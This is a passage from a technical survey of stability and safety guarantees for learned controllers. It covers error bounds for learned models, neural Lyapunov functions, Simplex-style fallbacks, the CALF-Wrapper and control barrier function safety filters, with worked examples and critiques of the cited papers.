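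The test set has 105 problems on stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety. Of these, 80 come from earlier literature and the rest are extended or new. Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 problems (77.1 per cent) and found no proof for the other 24. A single proposal without feedback succeeded on 63 problems (60 per cent), and repeated corrections added 18. Solvers alone confirmed 59 of the 81 final certificates, and the other 22 needed Lean.

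The stability problems accept a weak Lyapunov function, with V̇ ≤ 0. Such a function proves that the state stays near the equilibrium, but not that it returns there. An invariance step could prove the return, but none of the conditions that Cao and colleagues set for the four tasks includes one. Liu and Fitzsimmons's derivative test could supply the missing condition for polynomial systems. The proofs for monotone and position-reading networks are short enough that they could plausibly be formalized next in Lean or Rocq.

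## 2017–2026: Guarantees when the model is learned or disturbed

A Lyapunov proof applies to the equations it uses, and no equations describe a machine exactly. The quadrotor proof by Dai and colleagues held for a network model but not for the original equations, which can themselves differ from a real quadrotor. To extend a proof to the machine, an engineer has to bound the error and show that V decreases despite it.

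### From an error bound to a distance from the target

Let f(x, u) be the machine's true law of motion and f̂(x, u) the model, and suppose they never differ by more than ε_m. Suppose also that the sensors misreport the state by at most s, and that the network on the machine differs by at most a from the controller π in the proof. If f̂ changes by at most L_u per unit of command, and π by at most L_π per unit of state, the true closed loop is

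ẋ = f̂(x, π(x)) + e,  |e| ≤ E = ε_m + L_u(L_π s + a).

If V̇ ≤ −α(|x|) under the model and the gradient of V is never longer than M, then on the machine

V̇ ≤ −α(|x|) + ME.

This is the ISS inequality with the error as its input. V falls whenever |x| exceeds μ, where α(μ) = ME. If V lies between two class K∞ functions α₁(|x|) and α₂(|x|), the state settles in the sublevel set V ≤ α₂(μ), and so within distance α₁⁻¹(α₂(μ)) of the target. This sublevel set must fit inside the region the proof covers.

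In the pendulum example with b = 1, the motor supplies the damping torque −ω from a measured velocity. If the model's torque is wrong by up to 0.006 and the velocity reading by up to 0.004, the total torque error is at most 0.01. The strict function W from the earlier calculation then falls whenever r, the combined size of sin θ and ω, exceeds 0.045. Near the bottom, W lies between r²/4 and about 3r²/4, so the final bound on r is √3 times larger, or 0.078. This guarantees that the pendulum ends up within about 4.5 degrees of the bottom, although a constant torque of 0.01 would hold it only 0.6 degrees away.

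The system can still converge if the error vanishes at the target. If only the damping coefficient is wrong, by 10 per cent, the torque error is at most 0.1|ω|, and Ẇ ≤ −0.25r² + 0.112r², which is still negative away from rest.

### A region of attraction that grows with data

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues learned the error bound from measurements. They started from a rough model and used Gaussian-process regression to estimate what it left out. For each state and command, this method gives a best estimate μ of the next state and a standard deviation σ, which is small near existing data. They assumed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of μ for all states, commands and amounts of data at once.

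The proof checks V on a grid in which every state is within τ of a grid point. At each grid point it requires

V(μ) + L_V βσ < V(x) − Lτ,  L = L_V L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V,

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the machine and the controller. The left-hand side is the largest value that V could have after the next step. The term Lτ covers the states between grid points. If the inequality holds throughout a sublevel set, that set is a region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. Very close to the target V is smaller than Lτ, so the inequality fails there and the proof needs a separate local argument.

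New data can enlarge the region. The algorithm considers only commands that keep the state in the current region, even in the worst case within the confidence bounds. It tries the one with the most uncertain outcome, updates the model, retrains the controller and looks for a larger sublevel set. It needs an initial controller that already stabilises a small neighbourhood of the target.

The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model was linear, underestimated the mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, a ReLU network with two layers of 32 units had a much larger certified region than the initial controller, and this region lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning.

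The guarantee in this run was weaker than the theorem's. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value was so conservative that learning would have needed much more data. As they note, this gives high confidence at each state separately, but not jointly at all states. A region of attraction needs joint confidence because a trajectory passes through many states.

### A neural model with a worst-case bound

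Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, avoided probabilities by fitting a neural network φ to the machine and bounding its error between samples. Let K_f and K_φ be the Lipschitz constants of the machine and the network. If every state and command lies within δ of a sample, and the network's error at the samples is at most α, then everywhere

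|f − φ| ≤ K_f δ + α + K_φ δ.

A satisfiability solver then has to show that V decreases under φ at a rate greater than M times this bound. As with known equations, it has to leave out a small ball around the equilibrium.

Better training reduces only α. With K_f = K_φ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.1 even if the network fits every sample perfectly. Halving δ takes about 8 times as many samples for a pendulum with one motor, and about 65,000 times as many for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and four rotors. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three small systems: a pendulum, a Van der Pol oscillator and a wheeled vehicle following a path.

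### Comparing two trajectories

A learned model may put the equilibrium in the wrong place. Incremental ISS, like a contraction certificate, avoids this problem by comparing two trajectories with each other. It bounds the distance between them by the sum of two terms: one depends on their initial distance and decays over time, and the other grows with the largest difference between their inputs.

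Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), in *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, train a network V(x, x̂) to prove this property for a machine whose equations they treat as unknown. V must lie between two increasing functions of |x − x̂|, and after each step it must satisfy

V(x⁺, x̂⁺) − V(x, x̂) ≤ −α₃(|x − x̂|) + σ(|u − û|).

The goal of training is to satisfy all the conditions at pairs of sampled states with a margin −η, where η is negative. If η + ℒr ≤ 0, where r is the greatest distance from any state to its nearest sample and ℒ combines the Lipschitz constants, the conditions should hold everywhere. This test is part of the training loss, so no solver has to run after training.

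The test cannot succeed when the two states coincide. V must then be zero, but the margin η is negative and requires V to be at least −η and at most η. In the larger of the two examples, an electric motor with two state variables, the published numbers conflict for every pair of states. With η = −0.01, V must be at least 0.01, but its upper limit is at most 0.04|x − x̂| − 0.01, which never exceeds 0.0013 because the states are at most 0.28 apart. The motor is incrementally ISS, since each step shrinks any difference by about 10 per cent, but this certificate does not prove it. A repaired test could cover only pairs that are some distance apart, and would leave a permanent offset in the bound.

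*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems* (Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap, 2026) shows how to avoid such an offset. A model error is a fixed function of the state, so two nearby states have nearly the same error. Consider ẋ = −10x + e(x), where |e| ≤ 0.5 and the slope of e is at most 2. If e could be any disturbance, the state might keep moving forever within 0.05 of the target. But because e depends only on x, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at least as fast as exp(−8t), so they all converge to a single resting point within 0.05 of the target.

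Their controller also keeps the state safe. Let the safe set be h(x) > 0 and choose a point x_c inside it. The new coordinates z = (x − x_c)/h(x) send the boundary of the safe set to infinity, so the state is safe as long as z stays bounded. In these coordinates the closed loop is

ż = −λz + v + Je − λ_d JJᵀz,

where v is an outside input, e is the error of a Gaussian-process model, and J is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x. J grows without limit near the boundary and amplifies the error, but the last term grows with it. If |v| ≤ v̄ and |e| ≤ ē, then |z| cannot rise once

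|z|² ≥ v̄²/λ² + ē²/(2λλ_d).

If λ also meets a second condition, the trajectories converge to each other. Both results hold simultaneously with high probability over the noise in the training data. If the error bound is correct, the guarantee covers every initial state in the chosen part of the safe set for all future time.

The method requires at least as many independent commands as state variables, so it does not apply to a pendulum with one motor, which has two state variables and one command.

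### Larger machines with a known error bound

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, take the error bound as given and concentrate on making verification faster. The machine obeys ẋ = f(x, u) + Gd, where f and G are known and the disturbance d is never larger than a known function ε(x). The worst disturbance pushes straight up the slope of V, so it is enough to prove that

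∇V·f + |∇V G| ε(x) ≤ −ω(x)

outside a ball of radius μ, where ω is a positive margin.

V and the controller are networks whose layers have built-in limits on how much they stretch distances. These limits also bound the second and third derivatives of V, so the verifier can approximate V on each box by a polynomial with a known maximum error. Halving the width of a box halves the error of a bound based only on the Lipschitz constant, but quarters it if the bound also uses the slope at the centre. For a smooth function of n variables and a tolerance δ, using the slope reduces the worst-case number of boxes from order (1/δ)ⁿ to order (1/δ)^(n/2).

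On one graphics processor, checking the decrease condition took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum, 13 seconds for a cart balancing a pole, 8.4 minutes for a planar quadrotor and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables. The solver dReal exceeded its time limit on every system except the pendulum. For the pendulum, the verified invariant set covered 72 to 75 per cent of the state space, compared with 29 per cent for an earlier neural method and 23 per cent for a linear controller.

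The proof for the pendulum allows for a sinusoidal torque of 0.1 newton metres and some unmodelled friction. It guarantees a decrease in V only at distances of 0.3 or more from the upright position. In simulations started at the edge of the region, the state settled within 0.05 of upright after 9.65 seconds on average, so the guarantee is again much looser than the observed behaviour.

### A stability probability from a finite number of runs

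Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, use no model at all. They allow random motion and call the loop stable if the mean squared distance from the target tends to zero. They record M runs of T steps each and average

L(x_(t+1)) − L(x_t) + α₃c(x_t),

where L is a learned Lyapunov function and c is the squared distance from the target, capped at c̄. If the average is at most −ε, and T is large enough, their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of stability that approaches one as M grows.

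But no run can be long enough. Within a run, the changes in L cancel except for the first and last values. L is never negative and is at most α₂c̄ for some constant α₂, so the average cannot be below −α₂c̄/T. This means that ε ≤ α₂c̄/T. The theorem also requires

ε ≥ (α₂ + α₃)c̄ T^(γ−1),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and describes how slowly the distribution of states settles. For any T above 1, the right-hand side is larger than α₂c̄/T, so the two conditions contradict each other. In the long run the average change in L is zero, and the test would have to show that the average distance is zero too. A finite sample cannot show this with a margin to spare.

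The published settings illustrate the gap because they require runs of more than 150,000 steps, while the actual runs had 250. In simulation, the training algorithm still balanced a pole on a cart and brought the cart to its target position, while the standard algorithm REINFORCE left the cart off target and the pole oscillating. So far, these results are experimental evidence and do not establish a probability of stability.

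### Training towards a stable surrogate

Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, assume that the machine's equations are known and introduce a model error on purpose. Let F(x) be the closed loop's velocity and q the unit vector in the direction of ∇V. The surrogate

F̂ = F − q max(0, q·F + ω)

changes the velocity just enough for V to fall at the rate ω|∇V| or faster. V has the required shape by construction, so the surrogate is globally asymptotically stable for any weights. Training then reduces the mismatch e = |F − F̂| on sampled states. The general inequality becomes

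V̇ ≤ −|∇V|(ω − e),

which proves that V falls under the true equations wherever e < ω.

Wherever e is positive, ω − e equals −q·F, so the condition e < ω means that V̇ < 0. The surrogate provides a useful training loss, but it doesn't make verification easier, because an engineer still has to check the usual inequality. Pauli and Barreau checked it on a grid, found violations only near the origin, and state that they did not verify it formally. A linear term in the controller guarantees stability in some ball around the origin, but the proof does not give its radius.

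In the first example, which has two state variables, the learned controller converged from all 24 test states in each of five training runs, while a linear controller converged from eight. In the second, a Van der Pol oscillator, requiring a fast decrease led to a peak command of 8,614. Relaxing this requirement far from the target cut the peak to 28.7 but increased the settling time from 6.0 to 12.6 seconds. The proof does not cover a motor that cannot deliver such commands.

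### Where the error bound comes from

Critics object that the error bound or Lipschitz constant in these methods is often itself an estimate. The table lists the assumptions each method requires.

| Work | Assumptions about the machine | Guarantee | Largest system tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | Rough model, Lipschitz constants, limited complexity of the model error, a first safe controller | Probabilistic | Pendulum, 2 state variables |
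| Zhou and colleagues | Lipschitz constant, linear model at the target | Certain | Pendulum, 2 state variables |
| Basu and colleagues | Lipschitz constants, access to samples from the whole region | Intended to be certain, but the conditions conflict | Motor, 2 state variables |
| Sangeerth and colleagues | Effect of commands, limited complexity of the unknown part | Probabilistic | Van der Pol and Lotka–Volterra systems |
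| Wei and colleagues | Nominal equations, bound on the disturbance | Certain, up to solver tolerance | Robot arm, 8 state variables |
| Han and colleagues | Convergence rate of the state distribution | Intended to be probabilistic, but the conditions conflict | Cart and pole, 4 state variables |
| Pauli and Barreau | Exact equations | Certain only near the target; elsewhere tested on a grid | Van der Pol oscillator, 2 state variables |

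Berkenkamp and colleagues say that safe learning of this kind is impossible without some such assumption. Engineers who estimate the Lipschitz constant from the same samples tend to get too small a value if they use the steepest slope between two samples, because that slope can never exceed the true constant. Statistical methods extrapolate from the observed slopes, but the result is still an estimate.

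Basu and colleagues estimate a Lipschitz constant of 0.048 for the motor's dynamics, but the printed equations multiply the current by 0.9 at each step, so the true constant is at least 0.9. The final test passes only for constants up to about 0.76, so it would have failed with the correct value even without the conflict described above. Their other example contains √x on an interval that starts at zero, where the slope is unbounded, so no Lipschitz constant exists. An engineer can expose this kind of weakness by reporting the largest constant for which the proof still holds and comparing it with the machine's known physics.

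A Gaussian process replaces the Lipschitz constant with a bound on a norm that measures how complicated the unknown function is. Berkenkamp and colleagues and Sangeerth and colleagues both assume they know this bound. This bound is harder to relate to a physical machine than a maximum force or speed, and if it is too small, the stated probability is wrong.

Wei and colleagues answer the criticism by limiting their claim. They say that their method does not certify an unknown machine, and that its guarantee is exactly as strong as the error bound supplied to it. A hard bound gives a certain guarantee, and a bound with 95 per cent confidence gives a guarantee with the same confidence. They treat finding the bound as a separate problem, so the safety case still needs evidence for the bound.

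*Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) instead uses the universal approximation property of neural networks to derive a finite error bound, and from that a bounded tracking error. But the property guarantees only that some sufficiently large network is accurate. It does not give a numerical error bound for the trained network, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate how close the machine stays to its target.

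An error bound can also stop holding as a rocket burns fuel or a road becomes slippery. If sensors can measure the changing quantity p, both the controller and V can depend on it. V̇ then has an extra term, (∂V/∂p)ṗ, so a proof also needs a limit on how fast p changes. *Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) trains such controllers for a pendulum with one changing parameter and a quadrotor with three. It tests the Lyapunov conditions empirically but does not prove them.

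## 2001–2026: Learned controllers that switch with a fallback or a safety filter

Engineers who cannot certify a trained network can pair it with a fallback or a safety filter that they can certify. A fallback is a simpler, certified controller that takes over when the network's behaviour looks dangerous. A safety filter changes the network's command only as much as needed to keep the state in a safe set. Either can keep a machine safe indefinitely, but it also changes the closed loop, so the machine may never reach its target.

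### The Simplex design

Lui Sha's Simplex design of 2001 combines an unverified primary controller, a verified backup and a monitor that switches between them. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) explains that autonomous systems often use this design because learned components for complex machines are hard to verify.

The safety argument requires only the backup's Lyapunov function V_b. Let K be a sublevel set of V_b that lies inside the safe set, and suppose the state starts in K. At each check, the monitor computes where the primary's command could take the state before the next check. If the state is certain to remain in K, the primary keeps control. Otherwise the backup takes over immediately. The state is still in K when the backup takes over, and K is forward invariant under the backup, so the state never leaves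 K.

This proof works for any primary controller, even a badly trained network or one that changes every day, as long as there is a limit on how far the machine can move between checks. If the state moves at most 5 units per second and the monitor checks 100 times a second, the backup has to take over at least 0.05 units before the edge of K.

### Why handing back can prevent arrival

If the backup keeps control after taking over, the state converges to the target, but the machine loses the primary controller's better performance. Designers therefore usually return control to the primary once the state looks safe again, which creates a switched system.

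Suppose the target is x = 0 and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. The backup gives ẋ = −x, but the primary, because of a training fault, gives ẋ = 1. The monitor switches to the backup when x rises to 0.9 and returns to the primary when x falls to 0.5. The state then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in 0.4 time units, falls back in 0.59, and repeats this cycle forever. It stays in the safe set but never gets closer to the target than 0.5. The loop has a dwell time, but the average dwell-time bound doesn't apply because the primary is unstable.

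A primary that is stable on its own can cause the same problem. If Branicky's first mode is the primary and his second is the backup, a single quarter-turn under the primary can raise the backup's function V₂ about 90-fold, which may be enough to trigger the monitor again. A primary can also bring the state to rest at x = 0.3. The monitor then does not trigger, and the machine stays in the wrong place.

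### Backups with a recovery deadline

Adhikary and Dey design backups that must bring the state back to the primary's preferred region by a deadline. They treat machines with linearised dynamics and controllers that can run at several sampling rates, so that a busy processor can choose a slower one. For each rate, a semidefinite program finds a backup and a function V = xᵀPx that satisfies

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α)V(x),

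together with the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the safe region. The backup takes over when the state leaves the preferred region. Among the backups whose sublevel sets contain the state, the supervisor picks the one with the largest αV(x), subject to the processor's limits. The primary resumes when the state is back in the preferred region and the current controller has run for at least two samples.

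The safety argument holds for any order of backups because each chosen backup keeps the next sampled state inside its own sublevel set, and all these sets lie in the safe region.

The deadline proof has two gaps. It requires (1 − α)^N ≤ (r/R)², where N is the number of samples before the deadline, r is the shortest distance from the target to the edge of the preferred region, and R is the longest distance to the edge of the safe region. This is enough when the sublevel sets are balls, but for ellipsoids ten times as long as they are wide, it guarantees only that the state comes within 10r of the target. Comparing the levels of V that fit inside the two regions, instead of the distances, would fix this for a single backup. When several backups take turns, the proof adds up the decreases in V but omits the upward jumps that can occur when the active function changes.

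The minimum stay of two samples prevents rapid alternation, but it would not stop the slow cycle between 0.5 and 0.9. Adhikary and Dey exclude such cycles by assuming that the primary is stable inside its preferred region. A learned primary would need its own certificate to meet that assumption, and Simplex was meant to make such a certificate unnecessary.

In simulations of an aircraft's pitch and an inverted pendulum, every plotted trajectory returned to the preferred region before its 2.5-second deadline without leaving the safe region. The method found backups for the aircraft at nine sampling periods from 20 to 300 milliseconds, and for the pendulum at eight. With a one-second deadline, the pendulum's certified regions were too small to use.

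### Learning how long to stay in each mode

A supervisor can prevent unproductive switching by requiring measurable progress before each switch. Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026), in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, apply this to linear modes whose matrices are initially unknown. Their setting has no fallback. An outside source reveals the next mode, and the algorithm learns a controller for each mode and decides when to switch. One example is a doctor who changes a patient's treatment and must give each drug time to work.

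If x_k is the state at the k-th switch, the rule requires

E|x_(k+1)|² ≤ ᾱ E|x_k|² + β̄σ²,

where ᾱ < 1 is the designer's choice, σ² is the noise variance and β̄ depends on the controllers. Repeating the inequality shows that the mean squared state at the switches eventually falls to about β̄σ²/(1 − ᾱ) or less, however long the sequence continues.

The inequality sets a minimum stay in a mode. If the state without noise shrinks as κ(1 − γ)^τ after τ steps, where κ ≥ 1 allows for temporary growth, the stay must satisfy κ²(1 − γ)^(2τ) ≤ ᾱ. For κ = 5, γ = 0.1 and ᾱ = 0.5, the minimum is 19 steps. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues estimate the matrices while the system runs, derive the minimum stay from the estimates, and bound the error in that minimum.

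They also bound the regret, which is the extra cost compared with a controller that knows the matrices from the start. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret grows no faster than

m^(1/4) n^(3/4) + n_b

for m modes and n switches, of which n_b are "malignant", meaning that they tend to make later switches more costly. If malignant switches stay rare, the bound on the extra cost per switch halves each time the number of switches grows 16-fold. All these guarantees concern averages, so a single run could still leave a fixed safe set.

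### CALF-Wrapper

In November 2026, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, published a rule that makes the switching stop. CALF-Wrapper combines a network trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback that is already known to reach a goal set. It uses the network's critic, a second network that training produces to predict future reward. Let v̂(x) be the critic's prediction at state x. The wrapper stores a record value v†, which starts at v̂(x₀), and at each step outside the goal set it applies these rules:

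- if v̂(x) ≥ v† + ν, the learned policy acts and v† rises to v̂(x);
- otherwise the learned policy acts with probability ρ_t, and the fallback acts the rest of the time.

The fallback always acts inside the goal set. The threshold ν is positive. The probabilities ρ_t may start as high as 1 but must have a finite sum, which holds, for example, if they shrink geometrically.

The proof first shows that, with probability one, the learned policy acts only finitely many times. Each new record raises v† by at least ν, and the wrapper caps the critic's output at v̄, so there can be at most (v̄ − v̂(x₀))/ν records. The probabilities ρ_t have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many random choices select the learned policy. The fallback therefore acts alone after some finite time, and if it reaches the goal from every state with probability at least 1 − ε, so does the combination.

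The wrapper's name is short for "Critic as Lyapunov Function", but the proof holds for any critic with an upper limit, even one that doesn't behave like a Lyapunov function or is unrelated to the task. Malaniya and colleagues added random noise of up to 200 times ν to the critic, and the goal-reaching rate remained 100 per cent in all four simulated tasks. A bad critic reduces the reward, but the system still eventually reaches the goal.

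The bound on the number of records can be too large to be useful in practice. For the pendulum, v̄ = 0 and ν = 0.0155. If the critic starts at −300, the bound exceeds 19,000 records, while a test episode has 200 steps. Malaniya and colleagues also derive bounds on the arrival time for fallbacks with a known convergence rate, but they do not evaluate these bounds in their experiments.

With a well-trained network and a cautious setting called Guarded, the pendulum reached its goal in all 100 trials, with an average return of −203. The fallback alone also always succeeded, but its return was −373. The network alone had a return of −341 and succeeded in 77 trials. On some tasks, combining the fallback with a poorly trained network gave worse results than the fallback alone. For an underwater vehicle, the Guarded return with such a network was −1,889, against −660 for the fallback alone, although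 the vehicle still always reached its goal. With a poor network, less cautious settings ran out of time more often, and the most permissive one reached the pendulum's goal in 2 per cent of trials.

CALF-Wrapper has no mechanism to prevent collisions or other violations on the way to the target, so its guarantee complements that of Simplex. Malaniya and colleagues leave a method with both guarantees to future work. One possible method, based on the counting argument, is to give a Simplex primary a finite total running time for each task. The monitor would keep the state in K, and the backup would bring it to the target once that time ran out.

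### Neural Lyapunov functions for several modes

If the modes and the places where they switch are known, engineers can try to certify the whole switched loop instead of relying on a supervisor. Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, train one function Vᵢ for each mode. Let Dᵢⱼ be the set of states where the system may switch from mode i to mode j. They require that

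- each Vᵢ is positive and falls along the motion of its own mode, throughout a region D except for a small ball around the equilibrium;
- Vⱼ(x) < Vᵢ(x) at every state in Dᵢⱼ.

Training follows the usual counterexample loop, with dReal as the verifier.

The second condition is stricter than the classical ones. Branicky's theorem and the average dwell-time bound both allow the active function's value to rise at a switch, as long as these rises do not build up over time. Huang and colleagues require it to drop at every switch, which lets a solver check their condition state by state, without computing trajectories.

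The stricter condition rules out some functions. When Branicky's two modes switch on a single line, switches from mode 1 to mode 2 happen on one half of the line and switches back happen on the other. A quadratic function has the same value at x and −x, so no pair of quadratic functions can drop at both switches. Neural functions need not have this symmetry. But if both switches can happen at the same state, V₂ < V₁ and V₁ < V₂ would both have to hold there, which is impossible, so the method cannot cover arbitrary switching.

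Huang and colleagues report success on four systems with two state variables, two of which are easy cases. The pendulum switches its damping between 0.1 and 0.3, and in simple units the earlier function W with ε = 0.05 already works for both values. The pair of linear modes is unstable under arbitrary switching, but with the chosen switching regions it can switch at most once. This follows from the functions V₁ = x₁² + 2x₂² and V₂ = 2x₁² + x₂², each of which decreases in its own mode. After a switch, the active function is at most 4.92, and it would have to be at least 6.48 for the system to switch back.

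Their stability theorem also omits a condition. It claims convergence from every state in D, although D need not be a sublevel set. A trajectory can therefore escape, as in the nonlinear three-mode example, where D is the disc of radius 3 and mode 1 is

ṡ = −s + 2s²v,  v̇ = −v.

The product z = sv obeys ż = 2z² − 2z. Starting from s = 2, v = 1, well inside the disc, s reaches infinity after about 0.35 time units without passing through the region where the system could switch to another mode. A sublevel-set check would repair the theorem. If all the sets Vᵢ ≤ c lie inside D, a trajectory that starts with its active function below c stays in D, because the value of the active function never rises.

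### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the primary's command entirely, whereas a safety filter corrects it only as far as necessary. Let the machine obey ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, let k(x) be the original controller, and let the safe set C consist of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. The function h is a control barrier function if at every safe state some command u satisfies

∇h·(f + gu) + a h ≥ 0

for a constant a > 0. (The general definition allows an increasing function of h in place of a h.) The filter chooses the command closest to k(x) that satisfies this inequality. Since h then cannot fall faster than e^(−at), it never becomes negative, and C is forward invariant.

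The filter often does nothing. Let η be the left-hand side of the inequality with u = k(x). If η ≥ 0, the original command passes unchanged. If η < 0, the filter adds the correction

−η gᵀ∇h/|gᵀ∇h|²,

which pushes the state away from the boundary just hard enough. The closed loop remains Lipschitz continuous if the inequality can hold strictly at every safe state.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that the filter can also create new equilibria in a loop that originally converged to the origin from everywhere. These equilibria always lie on the boundary of the safe set. While the filter is correcting the command, ḣ = −a h, and at an equilibrium ḣ = 0, so h must be zero. There, the original controller pushes the state into the boundary, and the correction cancels the push exactly. The equilibria's positions do not depend on a, so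 an engineer can't remove them by tuning a.

### A ball in the way

One of their examples has three state variables:

ẋ₁ = −x₁,  ẋ₂ = −6x₂ + x₃,  ẋ₃ = −x₂ − 6x₃.

Without a filter, every trajectory converges to the origin. The unsafe set is a ball of radius 1 centred at (2, 0, 0), and the filter can push the state in any direction.

Consider the circle on the ball's surface where x₁ = 2.4 and x₂² + x₃² = 0.84. At each of its points, the original motion heads into the ball at speed 6. The filter adds an outward velocity of 6, which leaves

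ẋ₁ = 0,  ẋ₂ = x₃,  ẋ₃ = −x₂.

The state therefore goes around the circle once every 2π time units and never reaches the origin. Mestres and colleagues show that this limit cycle exists for every choice of a.

The cycle is also the border of a trap. Let φ be the angle at the ball's centre between the state and the point (3, 0, 0), on the side of the ball farthest from the origin. For a state that the filter holds on the surface,

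φ̇ = sin φ (2 − 5 cos φ).

This is zero at cos φ = 0.4, or φ ≈ 66°, where the cycle lies. States with a larger angle slide round the ball and continue to the origin, while those with a smaller angle slide to (3, 0, 0) and stay there. The cycle repels nearby states, so noise would soon push a real machine off it, but the resting point at (3, 0, 0) is asymptotically stable and attracts every state on 30 per cent of the ball's surface.

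The trap comes from the original controller, which reduces x₂ and x₃ six times as fast as x₁ and so pulls the state back towards the axis behind the ball. Lowering the rate from 6 to below 3 removes both the cycle and the trap. The point (3, 0, 0) is still an equilibrium, but only states that approach it exactly along the axis stay there.

### What rules out the unwanted behaviour

Mestres and colleagues prove that if the safe set has a bounded boundary, then for any bounded set of safe starting states, all trajectories from that set stay bounded when the parameter *a* is large enough. The filter is then inactive on the edge of some large sublevel set of the original Lyapunov function, so no trajectory can leave that sublevel set.

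With two state variables and finitely many separate obstacles, making a large enough also excludes limit cycles. Every bounded trajectory then converges to an equilibrium, though perhaps not the intended one. Around a single bounded obstacle in the plane, if each unwanted equilibrium is either asymptotically stable or a saddle (a point that attracts along some directions and repels along others), the saddles outnumber the stable ones by one. At least one saddle therefore always exists, and the best outcome is that it is the only unwanted equilibrium. Without x₃, the filtered loop in the example above has three unwanted equilibria, with the trap between two saddles.

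Unwanted equilibria can also form a continuous line. Mestres and colleagues give an example in which every point on a segment of the boundary is an equilibrium, whichever stabilising linear controller the designer chooses.

A badly chosen safe set can force the state to infinity. Let a cart have position x₁, velocity x₂ and commanded acceleration u, so that ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u, and suppose the safe set is x₂ ≥ x₁ − 1. Any controller that keeps the state in this set has ẋ₁ ≥ x₁ − 1, so a cart that starts beyond x₁ = 1 moves away exponentially. Mestres and colleagues prove that such a safe set exists for every linear system with fewer independent inputs than state variables.

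Mestres, Mousavi and Ames (2026), in *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems*, found a simple test for linear machines with one linear constraint, cᵀx + d ≥ 0 with d > 0. The filtered loop follows one linear law while the filter is inactive and another, with a constant term, while it is active. Suppose the command affects the rate of change of cᵀx directly. Let A₀ be the matrix of the loop with the original controller, and let B be the matrix through which commands enter. If the filter weighs all commands equally, the test computes

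ξ = cᵀA₀⁻¹BBᵀc.

If ξ < 0, the origin is the only equilibrium. If ξ > 0, there is exactly one other. If ξ = 0, there are either no others or infinitely many.

For the cart with the controller u = −x₁ − 2x₂, the constraint x₂ ≥ x₁ − 1 gives ξ = 1, and the unwanted equilibrium has the cart at rest at x₁ = 1. The active law has eigenvalues 1 and −a, and the positive one makes some trajectories unbounded. The constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 gives ξ = −1 and the eigenvalues −1 and −a, so it has neither problem. With more state variables, the system can diverge even when both laws have stable eigenvalues, as in the earlier example of two continuous linear laws. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames therefore add a compatibility condition between the laws that guarantees exponential convergence from every state, and they use a convex program to find an original controller that meets it.

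These results assume that the original controller already stabilises the target, which for a neural network requires a separate certificate. Yang, Werner and de Sa (2025), in *CBF-RL*, instead apply the filter during reinforcement learning, so that the network learns to respect the constraint and can run without a filter afterwards. They tested this on navigation tasks and a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. A network trained this way may learn to steer around an obstacle instead of stopping behind it. Without the filter, however, the invariance proof no longer applies, so a guarantee requires verifying the trained network itself.
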